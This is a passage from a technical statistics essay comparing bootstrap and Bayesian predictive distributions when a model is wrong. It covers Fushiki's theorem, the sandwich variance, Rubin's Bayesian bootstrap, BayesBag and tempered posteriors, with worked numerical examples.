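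The gain is about 1/(4N²), so it shrinks much faster than the plug-in loss, which is about 1/(2N). The gain is 9% of the plug-in loss at 5 readings and 2.4% at 20. Fushiki and colleagues derived a general formula for the gain, which gives 1/(4N²) for a Poisson rate and 3/(4N²) for a normal distribution whose mean and standard deviation are both unknown. These gains are tiny for simple models with ample data. Breiman found much larger improvements with unstable trees, where refits differ a great deal and this kind of expansion can't be used to estimate the gain.

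### When the noise level is also unknown

The average of the refits can differ from the average of the posterior draws, because the posterior's centre depends on the prior. This difference matters when the analyst estimates the standard deviation as well as the mean.

Maximum likelihood estimates the noise variance by v, which is on average too small by a factor of 1 − 1/N. Each refit repeats the error, so the refitted variances average v(1 − 1/N). The refitted means vary with variance v/N, and the total is

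v(1 − 1/N) + v/N = v.

The bootstrap predictive distribution therefore has the same variance as the plug-in distribution but slightly fatter tails. With 20 readings, its 95% interval is about x̄ ± 1.98 √v, barely wider than the plug-in interval, and its coverage is also about 92%. The usual Bayesian prior, proportional to 1/σ, gives the exact t interval, as does calibration.

A Bayesian analyst would need a prior proportional to 1/σ⁵, which strongly favours small noise, to get nearly the same interval as the bootstrap. The refits behave like draws from a posterior, but few people would choose its prior. An improvement in Kullback-Leibler loss can thus leave interval coverage almost unchanged.

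### Refits as posterior draws

Rubin (1981), in *The Bayesian Bootstrap*, showed that a small change turns resampling into a Bayesian method. A bootstrap sample gives each original observation a weight. An observation that appears twice in a sample of five has weight 2/5, and one that is missing has weight 0. Rubin replaced these with continuous weights drawn uniformly from all sets of non-negative weights that sum to 1 (the Dirichlet(1, …, 1) distribution).

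To draw the weights, the analyst generates one random number per observation from an exponential distribution and divides each by their total. Suppose she generates 0.2, 1.5, 0.9, 0.4 and 2.0 for the five numbers 1, 3, 4, 5 and 7. They total 5, so the weights are 0.04, 0.30, 0.18, 0.08 and 0.40, and the weighted average is 4.86. Repeating this many times gives a posterior distribution for the population mean.

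Efron's bootstrap simulates how an estimate would vary between samples, whereas Rubin's simulates what the analyst should believe about the parameter after seeing one sample. The two give nearly the same results. Clyde and Lee point out in *Bagging and the Bayesian Bootstrap* that, with N observations, Efron's weights have (N + 1)/N times the variance of Rubin's. The average of the five numbers has variance 0.8 under Efron's bootstrap and 0.67 under Rubin's, and with 20 observations the gap falls to 5%. When Clyde and Lee used Rubin's weights for bagging on Los Angeles ozone data, the squared error of a regression tree fell from 23.9 to 18.6, compared with 18.8 for Breiman's bagging.

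Continuous weights also avoid a practical problem with the ordinary bootstrap. An ordinary bootstrap sample leaves out about 37% of the observations, and occasionally has too few distinct ones to fit the model. A straight line, for instance, needs at least two different inputs. Rubin's weights are never exactly zero, so every refit uses all the observations.

Newton and Raftery (1994), in *Approximate Bayesian-Inference with the Weighted Likelihood Bootstrap*, applied Rubin's idea to parametric models. The analyst draws the weights, multiplies each observation's log-likelihood by its weight, and finds the parameter value that maximizes the total. This requires only a maximum-likelihood routine that accepts weights. Repeating it with new weights gives values that approximate draws from the model's posterior. The analyst can't specify a prior, but the method implies one, which Newton (1991)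 called an "effective prior" in *The weighted likelihood bootstrap and an algorithm for prepivoting*.

Lyddon, Holmes and Walker (2017), in *General Bayesian Updating and the Loss-Likelihood Bootstrap*, reinterpreted the same calculation. They put the prior on the unknown distribution that produced the data instead of on the model's parameter. Each set of random weights is a posterior draw of that distribution, and the weighted fit gives the parameter that best fits the drawn distribution. Under this interpretation the draws are exact, and they make sense even if no parameter value is right, because every distribution has a closest member in the model.

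Lyddon and colleagues proved that in large samples these draws have variance I/(J²N), the same as ordinary refits. So when the model is right, people who assume it and people who assume no model reach about the same uncertainty about the parameter.

### Ten successes in ten trials

Bootstrap averaging and Bayes can disagree even when the model is right. Suppose a device has worked in ten trials out of ten, and an analyst wants the probability that the eleventh will succeed. She models the trials as independent with an unknown probability of success, and this model is very unlikely to be wrong.

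Every bootstrap sample consists of ten successes, so every refit gives a success probability of 1, and so does their average. The parametric bootstrap does no better, because a fitted model with a success probability of 1 can simulate only successes. Rubin's weights do not help either, since they distribute a total of 1 among ten successes. A Bayesian analyst with a uniform prior gets

(10 + 1)/(10 + 2) = 11/12.

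Ten successes are weak evidence that failure is impossible. A device that fails one time in four succeeds ten times in a row in 5.6% of cases. If the true success probability is 0.9, ten straight successes occur 35% of the time, and the forecast of 11/12 then has a Kullback-Leibler loss of only 0.0017 nats. The bootstrap forecast has infinite loss, like the plug-in forecast for the coin that landed heads five times out of five. The claim that bootstrap prediction beats the plug-in distribution also fails here, because the two forecasts are identical.

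For any record of successes and failures, the average prediction over bootstrap refits equals the plug-in prediction. After nine successes in ten trials, 35% of the refits give a success probability of 1, but the average over all refits is exactly 0.9, the plug-in value. A Bayesian prediction with a uniform prior gives 10/12. The prior that matches the bootstrap here is the Haldane prior, proportional to 1/[p(1 − p)], which puts most of its weight near 0 and 1. It is the square of the Jeffreys prior, a common default in Bayesian statistics. Lyddon and colleagues note that, under certain conditions, the squared Jeffreys prior brings the Bayesian posterior closest to the weighted likelihood bootstrap.

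The failure occurs because resampling cannot produce an outcome absent from the sample. A model that assumes a shape for the distribution can partly hide this. For example, a normal model fitted to 1, 3, 4, 5 and 7 gives some probability to values near 10, because the normal curve extends that far. Without an assumed shape, the model can predict only values already in the data. Lopes, Polson and Sokolov (2026), in *Uncertainty Quantification*, show this for the model behind Rubin's bootstrap. As the weight on the prior vanishes, the predictive distribution for the next observation puts probability 1/N on each of the N observed data points.

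Rubin warned that both bootstraps rest on "somewhat peculiar model assumptions". Aitkin (2008), in *Applications of the Bayesian Bootstrap in Finite Population Inference*, quotes his doubt about assuming that the sample already contains every possible value. Aitkin then tested how much harm this assumption does when estimating a mean. He drew 1,000 samples of 40 families from a population of 648 and computed 95% intervals for average income. Rubin's method covered the true average 92.7% of the time, Efron's 93.3% and the standard t interval 94.5%. Giving a little prior weight to unobserved incomes within the sample's range did not help, with 92.5% coverage. Unseen values therefore matter little for a mean, because each contributes little to it, but they matter a great deal for predicting whether the next value will be one of them.

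Hjort (1991), in *Bayesian and Empirical Bayesian Bootstrapping*, proposed a version of the bootstrap that can produce outcomes not in the data. The analyst states a prior guess at the distribution, gives it the weight of *a* observations, and draws bootstrap samples of size *N* + *a* from a mixture. The guess has weight *a*/(*N* + *a*) in the mixture, and the *N* observed data points share the rest. As *a* goes to 0 this becomes Efron's bootstrap, so Hjort regards it as a Bayesian method with a vague prior.

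For the device, a guess of even odds with a = 2 gives a 1 in 12 chance of failure, the same as the uniform prior. A guess that 1% of trials fail, with the same weight, gives a 1 in 600 chance. Ten successes provide little evidence about which guess is better, so the forecast for an outcome that has never occurred depends almost entirely on the prior.

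## How the two predictive distributions differ when the model is wrong

In large samples, bootstrap refits and posterior draws have the same variance if the model is right. If it is wrong, their variances generally differ by a factor that more data does not change, so the two predictive distributions also differ. Fushiki worked out which one then predicts better, and by how much.

### Two variances for one estimate

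The comparison uses the average squared slope of the log loss (I above, G in Fushiki's notation) and its average curvature (J above, H in Fushiki's).

Statisticians call the slope of log p(y; θ) with respect to θ the score. At the best-fitting parameter, the score averages zero over the true distribution. G is the variance of the score there, and H is the average curvature:

G = E[(∂ log p/∂θ)²],  H = −E[∂² log p/∂θ²].

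Both averages are over the true distribution, which need not belong to the model. The model for the instrument is a normal distribution with standard deviation 1, so the score is y − μ. G is therefore the true variance of a reading, which is 2.25, and H is 1.

The posterior variance in large samples is about 1/(HN). For the instrument this is 1/N, and it would still be 1/N if the readings were scattered from −100 to 100.

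The estimate varies from sample to sample with a variance of about G/(H²N). With several parameters, G and H are matrices and the formula becomes H⁻¹GH⁻¹/N. This is called the sandwich variance because G sits between two copies of H⁻¹. For 20 instrument readings, the posterior variance is 0.05 and the sandwich variance is 0.1125.

*Maximum Likelihood Estimation of Misspecified Models* (White, 1982) showed that in large samples maximum likelihood estimates scatter around the best-fitting parameter with the sandwich variance. *The Bernstein-Von-Mises theorem under misspecification* (Kleijn and van der Vaart, 2012) proved that the large-sample posterior is centred on the maximum likelihood estimate but has variance H⁻¹/N. *LOO-PIT predictive model checking* (2026) cites this theorem but mistakenly gives the posterior the sandwich variance.

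The notation also varies between papers. Bochkina (2022), in *Bernstein–von Mises theorem and misspecified models*, uses V and D for G and H, while *Robust Standard Errors for Bayesian Posterior Functionals via the Infinitesimal Jackknife* (2026) uses J and H.

### What the bootstrap corrects

The posterior for the instrument's mean is too narrow. A 95% credible interval, which contains 95% of the posterior probability, is x̄ ± 1.96/√N. But the average of N readings has standard deviation 1.5/√N, so the interval contains the true mean only 81% of the time, however large N is. Kleijn and van der Vaart use the same model but allow any true variance, and show that the interval's coverage can be arbitrarily close to 0 or 1.

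Huggins and Miller (2023) give a severe example in *Reproducible Parameter Inference Using Bagged Posteriors*. They fitted a normal model with standard deviation 1 to six data sets of 100 observations, whose true standard deviation was 5. Five of the six 95% credible intervals missed the true mean. They also prove that 95% confidence intervals from two independent data sets must overlap at least 90.25% of the time if both have their stated coverage. Their formula gives an overlap of only 42% in this example. The instrument's credible intervals would overlap 94% of the time, above the 90.25% minimum, even though each covers the true mean only 81% of the time.

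The bootstrap corrects this fault. The average squared residual, v, estimates the true variance of a reading regardless of the manual's figure, and the refitted averages have variance v/N. The interval x̄ ± 1.96√(v/N) contains the true mean 93% of the time with 20 readings, and this coverage approaches 95% as N grows. In *The purpose of an estimator is what it does*, Andrews, Chen and Tecchio (2026) say that misspecification is the norm in economic models of the kind they study. They recommend standard errors that allow for it and say that the bootstrap will often work when a researcher is in doubt.

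That advice concerns parameters. To predict the next reading, the analyst needs the variance of the noise plus the variance of the estimate. With 20 readings the parts are:

| | Noise | Estimation error | Total variance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Truth | 2.25 | 0.11 | 2.36 |
| Bootstrap predictive distribution | 1 | 0.11 | 1.11 |
| Bayesian predictive distribution | 1 | 0.05 | 1.05 |
| Plug-in distribution | 1 | 0 | 1 |

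The bootstrap gets the estimation error about right, but its noise variance is too low by 1.25, as in the other two forecasts. This shortfall is more than 20 times the 0.06 that the bootstrap adds to the Bayesian figure.

### Fushiki's theorem

When the model is right and the true parameter is drawn from the prior, no forecast has a smaller average Kullback-Leibler loss than the Bayesian predictive distribution, a result that Fushiki credits to Aitchison (1975). Fushiki asked what happens when no parameter value gives the true distribution. The answer follows from the expansion used earlier to show that the two averages agree.

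Suppose an analyst averages the model's distributions over draws of θ that have variance s/N around the estimate θ̂ and are off-centre by b/N. To order 1/N, the averaged forecast is

p̄(y) ≈ p(y; θ̂) + (b/N) p′(y; θ̂) + (s/2N) p″(y; θ̂).

Its gain over the plug-in distribution is the expected reduction in log loss, E[log(p̄/p)]. Because p̄ and p are close, this is approximately E[(p̄ − p)/p], which equals

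(b/N) E[p′/p] + (s/2N) E[p″/p].

The ratio p′/p is the score, which averages zero at the best-fitting parameter. The first term therefore drops out, and with it the prior's pull on the centre of the posterior. The ratio p″/p equals the squared score plus the second derivative of log p, so it averages G − H. This leaves

gain over the plug-in distribution ≈ s(G − H)/(2N).

Let λ = G/H, which is the sandwich variance divided by the posterior variance. Posterior draws have s = 1/H and bootstrap refits have s = G/H². Substituting these values gives:

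- Bayesian gain: (λ − 1)/(2N)
- bootstrap gain: λ(λ − 1)/(2N)
- bootstrap advantage over Bayes: (λ − 1)²/(2N)

The advantage is a square, so it is never negative, and it is zero only when G equals H. With m parameters, the m eigenvalues λᵢ of GH⁻¹ replace λ. Each is the ratio of the sandwich variance to the posterior variance along one direction in parameter space. The advantage is then the sum of the (λᵢ − 1)², divided by 2N.

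Fushiki attributes the result to how the two methods get their spread. Each bootstrap refit uses a sample from the observed data, whose distribution is close to the true one, so the variance of the refits contains information about how the model is wrong. The posterior variance depends heavily on the assumed model and contains too little of that information.

The formula for the gain shows why the bootstrap predicts better than the posterior whether λ is above or below 1. When λ is above 1, spreading the forecast over several parameter values improves it, and bootstrap refits are more spread out than posterior draws. When λ is below 1, any spread makes the forecast worse, but the refits are less spread out than the posterior draws, so they do less harm. The plug-in distribution uses a single parameter value, so it predicts better than both averages when every λ is below 1.

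With several parameters, the plug-in distribution can rank between the two averages. For a model with λ values of 1.5 and 0.3, the Bayesian average is 0.1/N nats worse than the plug-in distribution and the bootstrap average is 0.27/N nats better.

This argument doesn't show that the sandwich variance is the right spread for prediction. When λ is above 1, the gain grows in proportion to s, so draws with more variance than the refits would predict better. For 20 instrument readings, the best spread for a normal forecast has variance 1.36, about 12 times that of the refits, because it must also make up for the missing noise. Müller (2013), in *Risk of Bayesian Inference in Misspecified Models, and the Sandwich Covariance Matrix*, justifies the sandwich variance more firmly, but for decisions about the best-fitting parameter. In large samples, those decisions generally have lower risk when a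 normal distribution with the sandwich variance replaces the posterior.

### The instrument with the wrong noise level

For the instrument, λ is 2.25/1, so by the theorem the bootstrap's advantage with 20 readings is about 1.25²/40 = 0.039 nats. A direct calculation gives 0.031 nats, because the theorem leaves out terms of order 1/N².

The wrong standard deviation costs 0.22 nats on every prediction. This is the constant c from the earlier formula for the instrument's loss, and no amount of data removes it. The average losses, in nats, are:

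| Readings | Plug-in | Bayes | Bootstrap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 0.276 | 0.244 | 0.213 |
| 100 | 0.231 | 0.225 | 0.217 |
| 1,000 | 0.2207 | 0.2200 | 0.2193 |
| No limit | 0.2195 | 0.2195 | 0.2195 |

The bootstrap forecast gets slightly worse as readings accumulate. Estimation error widens the forecast, which happens to make up for some of the missing noise, but this widening shrinks as the estimate improves.

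The general formulas give the same pattern. With one parameter, the extra loss beyond the permanent loss is λ/(2N) for the plug-in distribution, 1/(2N) for the Bayesian average whatever λ is, and λ(2 − λ)/(2N) for the bootstrap average. The bootstrap average's extra loss is negative when λ is above 2.

A better model reduces the loss far more than either kind of averaging does. If the analyst estimates the standard deviation from her 20 readings and uses the plug-in distribution, her average loss is 0.065 nats, less than a third of the bootstrap's 0.213.

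The difference in coverage is also small. With 20 readings, the Bayesian 95% interval is x̄ ± 2.01, the same as calibration gave earlier, and covers 81%. The bootstrap interval is about x̄ ± 2.06 and covers 82%. An interval with 95% coverage would be x̄ ± 3.01. With unlimited data, the bootstrap interval also covers only 81%.

Fushiki simulated this case and the opposite one, in which the true standard deviation is 0.5 and the model still assumes 1, so λ is 0.25. With 20 readings, the plug-in distribution has the smallest loss, at 0.324 nats, followed by the bootstrap at 0.329 and Bayes at 0.343. All three intervals are much too wide and cover nearly every reading.

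In another pair of simulations, Fushiki fitted a gamma distribution with its shape parameter fixed at 2 to data from two different log-normal distributions. The bootstrap average again beat the Bayesian average. λ is 0.19 in one case and 0.57 in the other, so in large samples the plug-in distribution would beat both averages. Fushiki's plots for these examples compare only the two averages.

### A straight line fitted to a curve

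Fushiki's regression example has inputs x spread evenly between 0 and 1. The outcome y has mean √x and normal noise with variance 0.01. The model is a straight line through the origin, y = ax, with the correct noise variance and only the slope a unknown. The model is wrong because no straight line matches √x.

The best-fitting slope is

a = E[x√x]/E[x²] = 0.4/(1/3) = 1.2.

The line 1.2x is below the curve until x = 0.69 and above it afterwards. The gap reaches 0.21 near x = 0.17 and 0.2 at x = 1, about twice the standard deviation of the noise.

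The score for the slope is x(y − ax)/0.01, so its variance includes the gap as well as the noise:

G = (E[x²(√x − 1.2x)²] + 0.01 E[x²])/0.01² = (0.00467 + 0.00333)/0.0001 = 80.

The curvature is H = E[x²]/0.01 = 33.3, which gives λ = 2.4. More than half of G comes from the gap. The slope varies between samples partly because their inputs differ, so the line is fitted to different parts of the curve.

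Bootstrap refits reproduce this variation because Fushiki resamples whole pairs (x, y). With 100 observations, the refitted slopes have a standard deviation of about 0.027, compared with 0.017 for the posterior draws. This wider spread gives the bootstrap an advantage of only 1.4²/200 = 0.0098 nats. The permanent loss is about a hundred times as large. It equals the average squared gap divided by twice the noise variance, or 0.02/0.02 = 1.0 nats.

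At x = 1, outcomes average 1.0, but the line predicts 1.2. The Bayesian interval has a half-width of 0.199 and the bootstrap interval has one of 0.203, so they cover about 50% and 51% of outcomes there. Even with unlimited data, 95% intervals around the best-fitting line would cover only about 71% of outcomes on average, and about 45% near x = 0.17.

Fushiki also tried a curve with mean x^1.5, which is closer to a straight line. For that curve, λ is about 1.6. With 100 observations, the advantage is 0.0017 nats, compared with a permanent loss of 0.26 nats.

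Fixing the noise variance at its true value of 0.01 makes this example look worse than ordinary regression. An analyst who estimates the variance from the residuals will get about 0.03, because the residuals include the gap between the curve and the straight line. The permanent loss then falls to 0.55 nats, and average coverage rises to about 97%, although it is still only 91% near x = 0.17. The λ values for the slope and the noise level are about 0.81 and 0.67. Both are below 1, so estimating the noise variance changes the ranking of the three forecasts, and the plug-in distribution now beats both averages.

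### Where the theorem applies

The theorem assumes independent observations. Suppose the 20 instrument readings were really 10 readings, each recorded twice. Their average would have variance 2.25/10 = 0.225, but refits to individually resampled readings would have variance of about 0.10. The bootstrap would then understate the estimation error too.

It also assumes a weak prior, because the posterior must depend mainly on the data. Fushiki notes that Bayesian prediction with strong prior information can differ a lot from plug-in prediction and sometimes works very well.

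The theorem requires a sample large enough that terms of order 1/N² don't matter, and larger values of λ require larger samples. In Huggins and Miller's example with a true standard deviation of 5, λ is 25. With 100 observations, the theorem gives an advantage of 2.9 nats, but the actual advantage is about 2.3 nats.

The theorem also requires the posterior to concentrate around a single best-fitting parameter. In simulations Bochkina describes, the posterior instead settles on a mixture of distributions from the model. This mixture can be closer to the true distribution than any single distribution in the model, so the Bayesian average may then do better than the theorem implies.

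Fushiki argues that the result matters most when the model is moderately wrong. If the model is badly wrong, the difference between the two averages is unimportant, and the analyst will usually look for a better model anyway. If it is only slightly wrong, the bootstrap's advantage is tiny. For a normal model whose noise variance is slightly wrong, the permanent loss is about (λ − 1)²/4, so the bootstrap's advantage is about 2/N of that loss, or 2% with 100 readings.

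The difference could be larger for models with many parameters, because the advantage is a sum over parameters. If a regression with 50 coefficients fixes the noise standard deviation at 1 when the true value is 1.5, then λ = 2.25 for every coefficient. With 1,000 observations, the advantage is 50 × 1.25²/2,000 = 0.039 nats, the same as for one parameter and 20 readings. Fushiki expected much larger differences in high-dimensional problems than in the simulations, but did not test the method on real data.

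The theorem is therefore a reason to prefer the bootstrap average to the Bayesian one when an analyst has to use a suspect model with a weak prior, but not a reason to trust either interval. Other methods change the Bayesian calculation itself. For example, *Predictively Oriented Posteriors* (2025) proposes building the posterior around predictive performance.

### Using λ to detect a wrong model

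An analyst can estimate λ from her data by dividing the average squared score by the average curvature, both evaluated at the fitted parameter. An estimate far from 1 is evidence that the model is wrong. For the instrument, the estimate is v, the average squared residual. If the manual's standard deviation of 1 were right, v would exceed 1.51 in only 5% of samples of 20 readings. With the true standard deviation of 1.5, v exceeds 1.51 in about 82% of such samples, so the analyst would usually detect the error.

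For a Poisson model, λ is the variance of the counts divided by their mean. Counts with a mean of 4 and a variance of 10 give λ = 2.5, so the posterior for the rate has only 40% of the variance it should have.

For models without simple formulas, the analyst can estimate λ by dividing the variance of the refits by the variance of the posterior draws. Similarly, Huggins and Miller (2019), in *Robust Inference and Model Criticism Using Bagged Posteriors*, average the posteriors from many bootstrap samples. The variance of this average is approximately the posterior variance plus the sandwich variance, so dividing it by the posterior variance and subtracting 1 gives approximately λ. They use this comparison to build an index of mismatch between model and data, which also detected badly chosen priors in their simulations. They warn that the sandwich variance can be hard to estimate accurately.

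White proposed a formal test of whether G equals H. Golden, Henley and colleagues (2016) report in *Generalized Information Matrix Tests for Detecting Model Misspecification* that for many years few people used it outside linear regression because it was unstable, possibly from comparing too many matrix entries at once. Some of their tests compare fewer numbers. One checks whether the diagonal entries of H⁻¹G all equal 1, and another only whether their average is 1.

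Golden and colleagues also show that G and H can differ even when the model's predictions look fine. They simulated yes-or-no outcomes from a logistic regression with linear, squared and cubic terms in one input. They fitted the right model and a wrong one that left out two of these terms and included an irrelevant input and a wrong transformation. The two models fitted almost equally well, with −2 times the log-likelihood at 9295.69 for the right model and 9295.94 for the wrong one. The estimates of G and H were close for the right model but quite different for the wrong one.

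A wrong model can also have λ = 1. Suppose the true outcomes follow an exponential distribution with mean 1 and standard deviation 1, which is strongly skewed and never negative. A normal model with its standard deviation fixed at 1 has H = 1, and its G is the variance of the outcomes, which is also 1. Refits and posterior draws then have the same variance in large samples, and the bootstrap has no advantage at order 1/N.

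Yet the permanent loss is 0.42 nats, almost twice that of the instrument with the wrong noise level. With ample data, the 95% interval runs from −0.96 to 2.96 and covers 94.8% of outcomes, so even its average coverage looks right. But every outcome it misses lies above it, and about a quarter of the interval lies below zero, where no outcome can fall.

If the analyst also estimates the standard deviation, the best-fitting distribution is the same, but the two λ values are now 4.6 and 0.44. The score for a standard deviation depends on the squared distance from the mean, so its variance reflects the shape of the distribution as well as its width. The faults that λ can reveal therefore depend on which parameters the model has.

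Checking the predictive distribution directly avoids this dependence. For each observation, the analyst fits the model to the other observations and computes the probability that the resulting forecast gives to values at or below the observed one. If the model is right, these probabilities are spread evenly between 0 and 1 in large samples. *LOO-PIT predictive model checking* shows that they generally do not become evenly spread under a wrong model, however much data there is.

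In the exponential example, the smallest possible outcome is 0, which is one standard deviation below the mean. The normal model gives a probability of 0.16 to outcomes at or below 0, so with ample data no outcome has a cumulative probability below 0.16 under the model. If the model were correct, even a sample of only 20 observations would have none in that range only about 3% of the time.

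## Ways to repair Bayesian prediction under a wrong model

An analyst who finds that her model is wrong can change the model, or keep it and change how she gets predictions from it. Either way, she first has to decide how to interpret the posterior she already has.

### What a posterior over a false model means

People usually read a posterior as the probability that each parameter value produced the data, but under a misspecified model no value did. *A General Framework for Updating Belief Distributions* (Bissiri, Holmes and Walker, 2013) quotes Goldstein's 1981 remark that "there is no obvious meaning for Bayesian analysis in this case".

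They answer that the analyst can hold beliefs about a different quantity, the parameter value with the smallest expected loss over the true distribution. This value can exist even if the model is wrong. It is the population median if the loss is absolute error, and the best-fitting parameter if the loss is log loss. For the instrument, the posterior is a belief about the true mean of the readings, which the analyst can hold while knowing that the manual's standard deviation is wrong.

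Bissiri and colleagues derive Bayes' rule from this idea by treating the choice of a posterior as a decision. Let π be the prior and l(θ) the total loss of parameter value θ on the data. The analyst gives each candidate distribution ν the score

(average of l(θ) under ν) + (Kullback-Leibler divergence of ν from π).

The first term is small when ν favours values that fit the data, and the second grows as ν moves away from the prior. Written out, the sum is

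∫ ν(θ) log[ν(θ) / (e^(−l(θ)) π(θ))] dθ,

which is smallest when ν(θ) is proportional to e^(−l(θ)) π(θ). With the log loss, e^(−l(θ)) is the likelihood, so the result is the ordinary posterior. They also prove that the penalty has to be the Kullback-Leibler divergence if the analyst is to reach the same posterior whether she uses two batches of data together or one after the other.

Jewson calls this the clearest account of Bayesian analysis with a misspecified model, but notes that it justifies the posterior only for someone who accepts the score as a good measure of candidate beliefs. There are at least two reasons to hesitate to accept it. First, multiplying the loss by a constant changes the width of the posterior without changing the best-fitting parameter, and when the model is wrong there is no obvious reason to set that constant to 1. Second, the best-fitting parameter may be a poor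 target, because the log loss grows without limit as the density of an outcome approaches zero. A few outliers can therefore change the best-fitting parameter a lot, and Jewson reviews other losses that avoid this.

Even if we accept the account, it is about the parameter and guarantees little about predictions of the next outcome. With unlimited data, a forecaster should be certain about the best-fitting parameter, and her forecast is then the best-fitting distribution, even if it fits badly. White, Bandy and Portone (2025), in *Inference in the presence of model-form uncertainties*, illustrate this by fitting a straight line to a noisy sine curve. As the number of observations grows from 15 to 50 to 250, the posterior tightens around a line that misses the curve.

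### Improving the model

The model in the instrument example is easy to repair. Instead of trusting the manual, the analyst treats the standard deviation σ as unknown and gives it the usual prior, proportional to 1/σ. With 20 readings, her interval is then the exact t interval, which covers 95% of new readings instead of 81%. Her average Kullback-Leibler loss falls from 0.244 nats to 0.051.

The old model is the larger model with σ fixed at 1, so the posterior for σ also measures how badly the old model fits. In a typical sample of 20 readings, the posterior probability that σ is 1 or less is about 0.1%.

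Expanding the model works for the curve too, though it takes more than one added term. The straight line through the origin fitted to √x, with the noise variance estimated, has a permanent loss of 0.55 nats. Adding an intercept cuts this to 0.10 nats, and also adding an x² term cuts it to 0.02. The average loss can still hide poor predictions at particular values of x. At x = 0, where outcomes average 0, the line with an intercept predicts 0.27, and its 95% interval covers only 31% of outcomes.

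In *Philosophy and the practice of Bayesian statistics*, Gelman and Shalizi (2010) argue that successful applied work looks more like proposing a model, testing its consequences and revising it than like writing down hypotheses and updating their probabilities. Some philosophers and statisticians see Bayesian updating as a complete account of learning from data, but it doesn't cover the testing and revising. Gelman and Shalizi complain that some theorists have actively discouraged people from checking their models.

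Updating cannot replace these checks, because it only moves probability among the models the analyst has written down, and the probabilities add up to 1 even if all of those models are wrong. Giving prior probabilities to several models doesn't solve this problem. Bissiri and colleagues, citing earlier work, note that it is unclear how anyone would choose those probabilities knowing that none of the models is correct.

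An analyst who checks a model by comparing her data with predictions fitted to the same data will detect misspecification too rarely, as Liu, Fisher and colleagues (2026) point out in *Detecting Model Misspecification in Bayesian Inverse Problems via Variational Gradient Descent*. If she revises the model after looking at the data, her final interval also leaves out the uncertainty from choosing the model that way.

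Sometimes a better model is impractical. Liu and colleagues work on seismic tomography, which reconstructs underground wave speeds from the travel times of seismic waves. A richer model would require changing the physics and writing new numerical methods to solve it. Jewson adds that a more flexible model can take too much computing or lose the structure that made the simple one interpretable, and may still be wrong. The other repairs are for people who have to keep their current model.

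### Averaging posteriors over bootstrap samples

BayesBag averages the posteriors from many bootstrap samples. Huggins and Miller use it both to make predictions and to detect a wrong model. They trace the idea to work on evolutionary trees in the early 2000s and the name to Bühlmann in 2014. The bootstrap predictive distribution, by contrast, uses only the best-fitting parameter value from each sample and has no prior.

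Huggins and Miller justify the average with a rule called Jeffrey conditionalization. If an analyst knew the true distribution of data sets but had seen no data, she could compute the posterior for each possible data set and average these posteriors, weighting each by the probability of its data set. She doesn't know that distribution, so she estimates it from the observed data, which gives BayesBag.

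The variance of a bagged posterior has two parts. To draw a value of μ, the analyst picks a bootstrap sample of M readings and then draws μ from the posterior for that sample. The variance of such draws is the average variance within the posteriors plus the variance of their centres. For the instrument with a flat prior, each posterior has variance 1/M and the centres have variance v/M, where v is again the average squared residual. The total is

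(1 + v)/M.

In general it is the large-sample posterior variance plus the sandwich variance, both computed for M observations.

With M = N = 20 and v near 2.25, the bagged posterior has variance 0.16. The true variance of the average of 20 readings is 0.11, so BayesBag overstates the estimation error, and its 95% interval for the true mean has about 98% coverage. The predictive distribution has variance 1 + 0.16, so its 95% interval is x̄ ± 2.11, which has 83% coverage. That is two points better than standard Bayes but still 12 points below the nominal 95%, because every averaged forecast uses a noise variance of 1. The average loss is 0.19 nats, compared with 0.213 for the bootstrap average.

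BayesBag does better than the bootstrap average here because it is wider and λ, the ratio of the sandwich variance to the posterior variance, is above 1. Putting its variance into the earlier formula for the gain over the plug-in distribution gives

(λ² − 1)/(2N).

When λ is above 1, BayesBag has a larger gain than either the standard posterior or the bootstrap average. When λ is below 1, it is the worst of the three.

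#### How many observations to resample

Nothing forces M to equal N. A larger M makes each posterior narrower and brings their centres closer together, so the analyst can choose M to make the bagged variance match the sandwich variance. Setting (1 + λ)/M equal to λ/N gives

M = (1 + 1/λ)N.

If the model is right, λ = 1 and M should be 2N. For the instrument, M should be about 29. Huggins and Miller estimate this value from a first run of BayesBag with M = N. When the estimate looks unreliable, they recommend M = N, which at worst roughly doubles the variance when the model is right.

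This choice of M is meant for the parameter. For predictions from the instrument, matching the sandwich variance brings coverage back down to 82%. To get a forecast of the right width, the analyst would have to resample only two or three readings at a time.

Huggins and Miller also turn the estimated M into their index of mismatch between model and data:

index = 2N/M − 1.

In large samples this equals (λ − 1)/(λ + 1), so it lies between −1 and 1. It is near 0 when the standard posterior has about the right width, positive when the posterior is too narrow and negative when it is too wide. It is 0.38 for the instrument and 0 for the normal model fitted to exponential outcomes, where λ is 1.

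The index can be undefined, for instance when the bagged variance is smaller than the ordinary one, which may mean a severe mismatch or a posterior with several peaks. In their regression simulations with a wrong curve, the index was undefined under all three priors they tried. It was also undefined for many data sets when the curve was right but the prior was too concentrated near zero. An undefined index is therefore a warning, but it doesn't show whether the likelihood or the prior is at fault.

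#### BayesBag in experiments

Huggins and Miller simulated regressions in which the outcome depended on the cubes of the inputs, but the model was linear in them. BayesBag improved the log predictive density by 0.2 to nearly 10 nats per test point. When the linear model was right, standard Bayes was sometimes better, by roughly 0.2 nats or less.

They then predicted violent crime rates in 1,994 US communities from 100 characteristics of each, using a Poisson regression. On held-out communities, the average log predictive density was −5.4 for the standard posterior and −4.3 for BayesBag. The difference of 1.1 nats means BayesBag typically gave the actual outcome about three times as much probability. Much of this gain probably comes from the Poisson model, whose forecasts are too narrow if the variance of the counts exceeds their mean. With 100 coefficients, BayesBag's averaging can widen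 those forecasts a lot.

For a sparse logistic regression on four cancer data sets, the differences were smaller, ranging from 0.018 nats in favour of BayesBag to 0.008 nats against it.

Another of their simulations, with a three-level logistic regression, suggests a reason to prefer BayesBag to refits. They grouped observations like births to the same mother in the same community, and gave the groups a correlation that the model left out. BayesBag predicted better than standard Bayes, and both predicted better than four maximum-likelihood methods, including averages over bootstrap refits. When the model was right, standard Bayes was best and BayesBag still beat the maximum-likelihood methods. The Bayesian methods probably did better because they average over the uncertain group effects and their spread, whereas each refit uses single values for the main parameters.

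Bagging the posterior takes more computing time because each bootstrap sample needs its own posterior. Huggins and Miller find that 50 to 100 samples are usually enough, and the posteriors can be computed in parallel.

### Weakening the likelihood

The constant that multiplies the loss offers another way to widen the posterior. The analyst raises the likelihood to a power η, the learning rate, before applying Bayes' rule:

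posterior ∝ prior × likelihood^η.

With η = 1 this is the ordinary posterior, and with η = 0 it is the prior. With η = 0.5, each observation counts as half an observation. Statisticians call the result a power posterior or tempered posterior.

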